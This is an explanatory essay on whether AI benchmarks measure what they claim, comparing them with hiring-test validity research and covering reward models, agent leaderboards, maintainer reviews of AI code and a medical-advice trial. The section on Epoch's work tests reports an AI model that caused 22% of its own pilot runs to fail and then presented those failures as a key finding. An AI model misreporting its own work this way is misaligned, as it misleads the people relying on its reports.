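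This result is convincing because the two kinds of benchmark share a method. Both use another language model to judge free-text replies, and three of the benchmarks supply both harmful and harmless requests. A shared method would normally raise the correlation, as with the teachers' ratings, but here it was negative. Over-refusal benchmarks also agreed with one another. OR-Bench, for example, correlated much more strongly with the others than with benchmarks for reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

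The gain of 0.062 from separate abilities is weaker support than it looks, because some of it probably follows from the negative correlation alone. A single ability in the equation above raises the chance of success on both benchmarks, so it cannot represent scores that move in opposite directions. The correlation also suggests that both scores partly reflect one general tendency to refuse. Testing whether a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones requires both scores, because only a model that can do so will score well on both.

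### Agreement that comes from the method

Most benchmarks do not pair concepts and methods as neatly as the school example, but some bias benchmarks come close because they score gender and race separately. Desai and colleagues found that the average correlation between different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the average for the same group on different benchmarks. A model's gender score therefore predicted its race score on the same benchmark better than its gender score on another. The opposite would be expected if the scores measured two distinct kinds of bias.

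The researchers also tested the effect of score format on benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The formats were multiple choice, free text that must match a reference answer, and free text that a language model judges. The researchers predicted how strongly each pair of benchmarks would correlate from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept, so format was about twice as strong a predictor. When they distinguished only between judged benchmarks and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

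The second comparison is hard to interpret because all the judged benchmarks in this test measure refusal, and only one refusal benchmark, a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, uses another format. A difference between judged benchmarks and the rest could therefore come from what they measure rather than from their format. The SG-Bench result is more informative. Its model rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of the judged refusal benchmarks, and its correlations with two reasoning benchmarks were about 0.5. But modeling separate abilities improved predictions for those two pairs more than for a typical pair of safety and capability benchmarks, so the multiple-choice version does not simply measure reasoning.

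Agreement between two measures is misleading when they share a source of error, as the A320's shock absorber and wheel-speed signals did at Warsaw. Benchmarks can also fail together if their questions have all leaked into a model's training data, or if they all use a judge model with the same preferences. Desai and colleagues checked for the effect of judge preferences by rescoring four benchmarks with a different judge, and their main results held.

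### A bias score that behaves like a reasoning score

BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage does not give enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it relies on stereotypes or because it reasons badly.

An earlier study suggested that BBQ accuracy behaves like a reasoning score, and Desai and colleagues tested this. They averaged the absolute values of its correlations with reasoning benchmarks and subtracted the same average for other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks. A similar test linked the fairness part of another benchmark, DecodingTrust, to knowledge. In that part, models predict whether people earn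 more than $50,000 a year from attributes such as age, education, race and gender. Differences between groups are penalised, so a model that knows more about real inequalities may get a worse score.

The BBQ result matters because developers rely on this benchmark. Of the bias benchmarks in the study, it was the only one that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and the only one that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Higher BBQ accuracy in a new model may show only that it reasons better than its predecessor.

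Correlations alone would not justify relabelling BBQ as a reasoning test. Bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another that almost any of them might correlate more strongly with something else. The content of the questions makes the case much stronger, because a model could answer more of them correctly by reasoning better, without any change in bias. This criticism applies only to BBQ's accuracy score, not to its separate bias score.

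### How factor analysis works

Comparing benchmarks in pairs becomes unwieldy when there are many of them. *Factor analysis* looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could explain the whole table of correlations. It treats each score as a weighted sum of the factors plus a remainder specific to that benchmark:

score on benchmark j = λ_j1 f_1 + λ_j2 f_2 + … + e_j

The f's are a model's values on the factors, and the weights λ are called loadings. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a single factor, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The analysis finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. The variation that the factors explain is called common variance.

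Anything that raises many scores together will produce a factor, even if it is not an ability, as age would for children's vocabulary and shoe size. Model size had a similar influence in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), which analysed 4,395 language models on 19 sets of questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. One factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and larger models tended to have higher values on it. When Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, the average correlation between question sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained some of the agreement but much of it remained.

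Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is a stand-in for size. In a model that included size and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and the ceiling at 100%, two large factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the common variance. But a model with the rescaling but not size gave nearly the same result, 41% and 37%, so the rescaling seems to have split the factor, rather than the inclusion of size.

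### Do economic benchmarks measure something separate?

Some newer benchmarks imitate paid work. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether they measure anything that general benchmarks miss. He used data on 12 benchmarks from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, as it stood on 6 July 2026. He classed four of the benchmarks as economic: GDPval, which covers professional tasks; Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line work; and two from the τ-Bench family, which test tool use in customer service and banking.

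Of the 548 model configurations on the leaderboard, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, so some of the 96 are the same model at different settings. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

The benchmarks agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. Release date explained about half of the variation in the models' scores on this factor (R² = 0.505). The analysis used release date where Kearns's study used model size, because developers have not published the sizes of most of the recent models.

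Removing the part of each score that release date predicted lowered the first factor's share to 59.6%. This fall of 14.9 percentage points was just short of the threshold of 15 that Zhu had set, but the 95% interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Release date also reflects real progress in training methods and data, so the adjustment removes some genuine capability. It is most useful to a buyer who is choosing between models released at about the same time and needs to know how they differ apart from the general trend.

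Zhu then applied two tests to the economic benchmarks, and they gave different answers.

The structural test was whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. A common rule is to keep a factor only if its eigenvalue, which measures how much variation it explains, is higher than random data of the same shape would produce by chance. With 12 benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to 12. In the original scores, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the random-data threshold of 1.79, but the second was only 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. The rule therefore kept only one factor, and the result was the same after the adjustment for date. By this test, there was no separate economic factor.

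When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same factor, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But a test of general knowledge that penalises invented answers had a loading of 0.69 on that factor, higher than two of the economic benchmarks, so "economic" may be the wrong name for the factor even if it is real.

In the prediction test, Zhu held out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either their average or three factors extracted from them. Zhu fitted each version on some of the models and measured its errors on the rest. The average alone explained 77% of the variation in economic scores, but the three factors predicted better, explaining 81%. Using the factors instead of the average lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance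 of 1.

Both results can be right because the tests measure different things. The structural test requires a second factor large enough to stand out from chance patterns across the whole set, which is difficult with only 96 configurations. The prediction test requires only that the remaining differences between models contain some useful information. For example, a pupil's average mark may predict their French mark well, and knowing that the pupil is better at languages than at science may improve the prediction slightly. That improvement can be real even if the school has too few marks to establish a separate factor for languages.

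The prediction test also does not show that the economic benchmarks contain something that the general benchmarks lack. Three factors improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks by 0.048 on average, slightly more than for the economic ones. When Zhu held out one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. Holding out all four together would have been a better test, but Zhu did not do so.

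The result also depended on the prediction method. The figures above come from ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs and keeps the weights small. A second linear method gave almost the same gain. But with two methods based on decision trees, which split the models into groups by their scores, using three factors increased the error, by 0.23 with one and 0.18 with the other. The tree methods were less accurate than ridge regression with either set of inputs, which is a good reason to give their results less weight. However, Zhu's plan had not specified a method in advance, so the advantage of using several factors is tentative.

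The case for showing the economic scores separately on a leaderboard is therefore modest. They contain some information that a single average loses, but so do the other scores. Neither test can show that the economic benchmarks measure useful work, because both only compare benchmarks with each other. Even if all 12 benchmarks agreed perfectly, a company that bought the top-ranked model might find that its accounts were no more accurate.

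## Predicting later or external performance

Checking whether a test predicts useful work requires a *criterion*, an independent measure of the target. For example, an employer can test applicants, hire some of them, and compare the scores of those hired with their supervisors' ratings a year later. *Predictive validity* is how well a measure forecasts a criterion observed later or in another setting. Psychologists usually express it as a *validity coefficient*, r, the correlation between the two.

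### What a validity coefficient means for a choice

Suppose an employer picks two applicants at random and hires the one with the higher score. If scores and job performance both follow bell curves and are related in a straight line, the probability that the higher scorer is also the better worker is:

P = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

| r | Probability that the higher scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|
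| 0 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 56% |
| 0.30 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 86% |

When test scores correlate with job performance at r = 0.30, the higher scorer of two applicants is the better worker 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If their scores differ by two standard deviations, this rises to about 67%.

A test this weak can still be useful to an employer with many jobs to fill, though it may give little help in choosing between two finalists. If the employer hires the top fifth of a large pool by test score, the new employees' average performance will be about 0.42 standard deviations above the pool's average, which is better than 66% of applicants.

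### Why observed coefficients can be too low

An employer that hires only high scorers never sees how the low scorers would have performed. Among the people it hired, test scores vary less than they did among the applicants, while motivation, luck and everything else that affects performance may vary as much as before. This lowers the correlation, an effect called *range restriction*. The standard correction is:

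corrected r = ru ÷ √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here u is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. If r = 0.30 and u = 1.5, the corrected value is 0.45 ÷ √1.1125, or about 0.43.

Errors in the criterion also lower r. Two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, so their ratings are partly noise. Dividing r by the square root of the criterion's reliability, meaning how closely repeated ratings agree, corrects for this. With a reliability of 0.60, the 0.43 becomes 0.43 ÷ √0.60, or about 0.55.

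Together the corrections nearly double the original 0.30, so the result depends heavily on their assumptions. The formula for range restriction assumes that the employer selected people on the test itself, that the relation between score and performance is a straight line, and that performance varies as much around that line among low scorers as among high scorers. An employer that hired no low scorers cannot check the last two assumptions. The correction for unreliability assumes that rating errors are random. If supervisors overrate talkative employees and the test also favours talkative applicants, r is already too high and the correction raises it further.

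The order of the corrections also affects the result. A reliability of 0.60 usually describes ratings of people already in the job, so the correction for unreliability should come first. In that order, the same figures give 0.53 instead of 0.55.

### Hiring tests

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised decades of research on how well hiring methods predict job performance. They reported only corrected coefficients, and their central predictor was cognitive ability tests, at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the estimates in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021, in print 2022) and lowered many of them.

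| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (planned questions and scoring) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored by what predicted performance before | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

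The changes came mainly from the correction for range restriction and partly from newer data. In a predictive study of a hiring test, researchers test people, usually applicants, and measure their performance later. In a concurrent study, they test people who already have the job. Calculating u requires the applicants' spread of scores, which normally only studies of applicants provide. Earlier reviewers took u from those studies and applied it to all the others, although about 80% of the studies were concurrent.

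Sackett and colleagues argued that this was a mistake because employers had hired the people in concurrent studies by some other method. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, u for that test is 1.67. If it hires the top half on an interview that correlates 0.50 with the test, u is only about 1.09. They found no correlations between different hiring methods much above 0.50, so they did not correct for range restriction where they lacked a sound estimate of it.

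The estimate for cognitive ability depended heavily on the correction for range restriction. Hunter had used studies by the US Employment Service, which gave its aptitude test to workers whose employers had not used the scores in hiring. The average observed correlation was 0.28. Correcting for a reliability of 0.60 raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction with a u of 1.5 raised it to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues calculated that a u of 1.5 was possible only if the original hiring method had correlated at least 0.80 with the test, which they considered implausible. They dropped the range restriction correction and calculated a weighted average of 0.31, which included newer American studies and European data.

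Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, objected that missing information about restriction does not mean there was none. They cited research putting u at roughly 1.3 to 1.4 for ability tests, and they saw no compelling evidence that restriction differs between predictive and concurrent studies. They proposed using the spread of scores from national applicant norms, reduced by about 10% because people who apply for one job are more alike than applicants in general.

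Oh and colleagues quoted a 1984 review as finding similar validities in concurrent and predictive studies. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues pointed out that the same sentence went on to report lower validities where employers had used the test in hiring. For ability tests, the average validity was 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where employers had not used the test, and 0.26 where they had. This is the pattern we would expect if Sackett and colleagues are right.

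They also applied Hunter's method, with the 10% reduction, to a newer set of Employment Service studies and found a u of only 1.06. For the older studies, other researchers' reanalysis implied a u of about 1.16 after the same reduction. With that value, the formula raises Hunter's 0.36 to about 0.41. The true figure for those studies is therefore probably above Sackett and colleagues' uncorrected value but well below 0.51. The disagreement has continued, and Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, again defended the tests' use in hiring.

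Correcting an old validity coefficient does not show whether it still applies. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2024) combined 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and found an average observed validity of 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. One suggested explanation for the lower validity is that manufacturing jobs dominated the older studies, while jobs now depend more on teamwork, which is less related to cognitive ability.

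The choice of criterion can matter even more. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites a large US Army project in which ability correlated 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers but 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency, both corrected for range restriction. An army would therefore reach different conclusions about the same test depending on whether it wanted to predict who can do the task or whom supervisors will rate highly.

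Validity also varies between workplaces, which an average doesn't show. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the validity of structured interviews lies between 0.18 and 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings. Biographical questionnaires have a lower average validity than structured interviews (0.38 against 0.42), but their lower bound is higher, at 0.26, so a cautious employer might prefer them.

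### Do reward-model benchmarks predict better models?

AI developers have a similar problem when they choose a *reward model*, which scores a language model's replies. They usually train it on examples in which people or automatic checks have marked one reply as better than another. They then use it mainly for *best-of-N sampling*, where a language model writes N replies and the reward model picks one, and for reinforcement learning, where developers use its scores to train the language model. Training a language model with every candidate reward model would be expensive, so developers use benchmarks that measure how often a reward model prefers the better reply.

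In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested their own benchmark against both uses. Most of its 1,865 items require a reward model to pick the one good reply out of four. To test best-of-N sampling, the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter language model write 16 replies to each question from seven other evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then chose among the replies. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen replies. Shared questions are unlikely to explain this correlation, because most of the benchmark's prompts were new and the researchers had checked for overlap with twenty common evaluations.

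For reinforcement learning, they trained the same language model with 17 of the reward models and averaged its results on nine tasks. The language model averaged 54.1 before training. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce weaker results, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similar results, close to the 60.3 that a simpler training method had achieved with the same preference data.

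Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. They had been built from a different base model than the language model they were training, and often did not improve it at all. Results also fell when a reward model had learned from different prompts than those used to train the language model. The benchmark could not reveal either mismatch because it tests a reward model on its own. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

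The benchmark probably predicted best-of-N results better because picking the best of 16 replies is almost the same task as picking the best of four. In reinforcement learning, the language model changes in response to the scores, so the reward model has to score replies unlike those in the benchmark.

Two papers from 2026 report other predictors of training results. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The share of correct verdicts only weakly predicted how well language models performed after training. A score that also considered whether the reasons were sound correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with performance on three benchmarks. The result is plausible because a reward model that reaches correct verdicts for bad reasons may go wrong on new replies. However, the evidence comes from the paper that proposes the score, and other researchers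 would need to repeat the test with different models.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models that adapt to individual users. The rank correlation between its scores and results after reinforcement learning was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks. For best-of-N sampling it was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for both of the others. All of these correlations are multiples of 1/35 after rounding, as they would be if six models were ranked. If only six were ranked, even 0.37 could easily be chance. On another statistic in the same comparison, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, the new benchmark scored 0.93, but the benchmark with a rank correlation of 0.03 scored 0.66, so a high value on that statistic is weak evidence that a benchmark ranks reward models correctly.

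### Do small training runs predict large ones?

Before training a large language model, developers choose the text it will learn from. They often train a small model on each of several collections of text and use the best collection for the large model. This works only if the collections rank in the same order for small models as they would for large ones.

*DataDecide* (2025) tested this with 25 collections, models of up to 1 billion parameters, and three training runs per setting, each with a different random starting point. It compared the collections in pairs and measured *decision accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the collection that was better for the small models was also better for the largest models. Models with 150 million parameters reached about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. By the formula for choosing between two applicants, 80% corresponds to a validity coefficient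 of about 0.81, much higher than for any hiring test. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, so about 60 choices were still wrong. These mistakes would matter little if they mostly involved collections of nearly equal quality.

Prediction is difficult partly because very small models fail most benchmark questions, whatever text they learn from. On questions with four options, they may all score about 25%, so their scores can't be used to rank them. A measure based on the probability that a model gives to the correct answer can detect progress earlier. If better text raises that probability from 10% to 20%, the measure shows the improvement even if the model still answers wrongly. *DataDecide* reports that measures of this kind give decision accuracy above 80% on five well-known benchmarks, using 0.01% of the computation of the large runs.

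Another common measure is *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that the losses of 57-million-parameter models generally correlated highly with those of 760-million-parameter models across training datasets, although the smaller models used 175 times less computation. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) warns that small models' loss on generic text predicts benchmark performance poorly. These findings are compatible because the first compares losses on the same task at two model sizes, while the second uses loss on one kind of text to predict performance on a different task.

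The choice of text matters even when both measures are losses. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) describes models of 70 to 510 million parameters trained on 55 data mixtures. Models of every size predicted the ranking of mixtures at one billion parameters well when the target was loss on one collection of web pages, but how well they predicted it varied with the target loss.

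The learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step, also affects how small models rank datasets. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) draws on more than 20,000 training runs. When the small models were trained at standard learning rates, their rankings had correlations below 0.75 with those of the large models. Much lower learning rates improved the agreement on nearly every measure. A developer who shrinks the model but keeps the usual learning rate may therefore choose worse data than one who also lowers the rate.

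*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) defines the task as finding the measure on a small model that correlates most strongly with a large model's results, for example from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The goal is sensible, but if someone tries many measures on the same few training datasets, one may rank first by luck. Testing that measure on datasets not used in the search would show whether it still predicts the large model's results.

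### Ranking agents by how well their scores transfer

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, apply the idea of predictive validity to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. They propose ranking agents according to how well their scores hold up under new conditions, not by average score alone. Their example is AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which agents help to maintain industrial equipment. They describe three degrees of change:

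- **Mild:** Rank the agents on some of the tasks and check the ranking on the rest, with the same mix of task types in both parts. A failure here would be damning, but a pass says little.
- **Moderate:** Rank the agents on all types of task but one and test them on the one left out. A buyer could then see whether a ranking for chillers also holds for hydraulic pumps.
- **Strong:** Change the wording but not the task, for example by paraphrasing the request, renaming the equipment, shifting the dates or adding irrelevant details.

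The main evidence comes from a competition with 149 teams, in which organisers compared public leaderboard scores with scores on a hidden evaluation. For planning, the rank correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams. Scores were 11.3 points lower on average in the hidden evaluation. For task execution, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45. The data therefore do not show whether public scores predict execution moderately or not at all, but they make a strong relationship unlikely.

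Range restriction may have contributed to these low correlations. The 20 planning teams shared only eight different public scores. If the teams with hidden scores were also among the best on the public leaderboard, the correlation across all entrants would probably have been higher.

Patel and colleagues also cite results about average scores rather than rankings. On a related benchmark, agents passed 84.1% of tasks about bearings but 42.7% of tasks about motors, and vaguer requests lowered the pass rate from 80.6% to 48.6%. These large drops matter to anyone who expected the original pass rate in practice. But if every agent's pass rate fell by about the same amount, the ranking would still be correct and a buyer would choose the same agent.

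To combine performance with stability, the paper suggests this score for each agent c:

PV(c) = α × average score − β × variation in rank across conditions − γ × spread of scores across tasks

The weights α, β and γ are not yet fixed. The last term uses the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If agents can only pass or fail each task, this range is 1 for an agent that passes 74% of tasks and 0 for one that passes 76%, so a tiny improvement could cause a large jump in the overall score.

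Patel and colleagues also make predictions that would count against their view if they failed. For example, they expect the correlation between original and new rankings to be below 0.85 for at least two of the three kinds of change, and they expect one of the top three agents to drop out of the top five in at least 10% of random splits. They promise to publish the position as refuted if these predictions fail in a controlled experiment, but they have not yet run one. Their proposal is a good test to require of a leaderboard, but there is still little evidence that current leaderboards fail it.

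### High correlations and close choices

A benchmark can predict well across many models and still be of little use for choosing between the best ones. Suppose its scores correlate at 0.90 with performance at work across models ranging from very small to very large. A buyer considers only the leading models, whose scores vary one-fifth as much. The formula for range restriction also works in this direction, with u = 0.2:

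0.90 × 0.2 ÷ √(1 + 0.81 × (0.04 − 1)) ≈ 0.38

The benchmark would identify the better of two models about 86% of the time if they were picked at random from the whole range, but only about 62% of the time if both were leading models. The rate falls because the differences between leading models are much smaller compared with everything else that affects performance, not because the benchmark is less accurate.

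An employer corrects r upwards to learn how a test works among all applicants, but a buyer considering only leading models needs the uncorrected figure for those models. The same caution applies to Zhu's predictions of economic scores, which covered configurations of widely varying ability. A study that reports a correlation across all models should therefore also report it among the strongest ones, with an interval, because a small group gives an imprecise estimate.

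### Prediction in a new population

A test can fail in a new population, as the password lock did in the care home, even if the original study was sound and its sample was large. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a widely used model from the company Epic that warns hospitals when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had performed well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients.

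Failures like this can happen because the new hospital treats older or more seriously ill patients, or because its doctors order tests at a different stage, so the same laboratory result may no longer mean the same thing. The criterion can also change if one study counts cases by billing codes and another by clinical signs. More data from the original hospitals would make the original coefficient more precise, but wouldn't show whether it applies to the new hospital.

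The best remedy is to measure the coefficient again in the setting where people will use the test. Sackett and colleagues similarly advise employers to treat published averages as a guide to promising methods and to look for studies from situations like their own. For AI systems, the new setting often includes people as well as new tasks, so a system's score on some examination questions may predict its score on others well but still be a poor predictor of what patients achieve with its help. The three tests that Patel and colleagues propose do not cover this change of setting, since all three stay within one benchmark. Patel and colleagues have no data on how often operators override the agents, or on whether higher-ranked agents lead to fewer incidents and false alarms.

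## Outcome data from real use and real work

*Outcome data* are observations of the result people want, made where they want it or in a similar setting. For an AI agent that helps maintain industrial equipment, these could be counts of breakdowns and false alarms at a working plant. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, they could be records of what patients decide to do after consulting it.

Researchers collect outcome data in two main ways. One is to judge the same work against both the requirement and the standard of the people who would use it, then see how often the two verdicts differ. This tests whether a pass indicates acceptable work. The other is to randomly assign people to do a task with or without a system and compare the results. This tests whether the system improves what people achieve, which can't be determined from the finished work alone.

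### Code that passes its tests

Maintainers of open-source software projects decide which proposed changes to accept. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers review AI-written solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified and published the results in March 2026. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and those three supply 95 of its 500 tasks. They reviewed 296 solutions from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 solutions, 265 had passed the benchmark's automated tests.

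METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written the code. It also gave them 47 solutions that human programmers had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so even good code often fails a second review. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

adjusted rate = model's acceptance rate ÷ 68%

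If maintainers accept 34% of a model's solutions and 68% of the human programmers' solutions, the model's adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68 = 50%.

On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their scores on the automated tests (95% interval roughly 19 to 29), and their unadjusted rates were 35 points below. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have accepted its work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the AI solutions that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

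The interval leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline, which comes from 47 reviews. The true baseline could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, so the gap could be from about 16 to 30 points. Like the correction for unreliable supervisors' ratings, the adjustment also assumes that the judges' errors are random. If maintainers recognised some of the human solutions from their own projects, the 68% baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

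The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some solutions did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing solutions functionally wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. A passing solution with poor style is therefore more useful to someone who needs a script for one afternoon than to a maintainer who will look after the code for years.

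METR counted every solution that failed the automated tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failing solutions to 27 tasks, and found one task where the tests had rejected valid work. With so few tasks, the true share of such tasks could be nearly 20%. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that required unstated details, so the real gap may be somewhat smaller than METR's estimate.

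Test scores also rose faster than maintainers' acceptance, by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release. For scikit-learn, one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

Each model had one attempt in the study, whereas a human programmer usually receives comments and revises the code. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The gap might be much smaller at a company that lets an agent respond to reviewers, but a company that accepts whatever passes its tests would get unrevised code like the code the maintainers reviewed.

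### Similar benchmark scores, different work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results against a rubric listing what it expects from an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task to the model.

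The two best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. According to Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Such a report could satisfy many items on a rubric and still mislead anyone who relied on it.

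An average rubric score can be much higher than the share of work that is ready to use. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 90%, but it meets all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models, and again none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. On Epoch's work, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A buyer who looked only at the index would have had no reason to prefer either model.

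The October results contain a similar mismatch. GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index and Fable 5.1 ranked below it, but they did equally well on the tasks. In both rounds, Anthropic's model did better at Epoch's work than you would expect from the index. The model may have a strength that benchmarks miss, or Epoch's kind of work may just suit it. Also, with only 11 tasks, a single task can move the average by up to nine points, so two tasks could account for a 17-point gap.

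Epoch dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The automation is direct evidence of a useful capability, but dropping the task makes the average score a poor measure of progress. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will be harder, and the average could stay the same while models take over more of the work.

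The Remote Labor Index gives each job a single verdict instead of an average over a rubric. It uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. A project counts as automated only if the AI's work is at least as good. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports automation rates of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent's rate was 2.5% when the index was launched. Some of the improvement may come from the newer models' better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and check its work.

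### Why researchers randomise people

None of these comparisons measures what a person gains from using a system. Developers who choose to use AI may finish more work than those who do not, but they may also be more skilled or have easier tasks. If researchers assign the system at random, the two groups will be similar on average in every other respect. The results of the group without it then show roughly what the other group would have achieved unaided, which is C(before) in Mondal and Bhardwaj's formula for utility.

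In early 2025, METR reported an experiment in which open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models of the time could solve 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. Part of the explanation may be that AI-written code can pass its tests but still need rewriting before a maintainer will accept it.

### A trial of medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly develops a severe headache on a night out. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

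Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios, supplied the lists of relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

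When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions, with the control group's odds of naming a relevant one 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the participants using the models named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

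The transcripts show where the models' advantage disappeared.

| Model | Names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentions one while talking to a participant | Participant names one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

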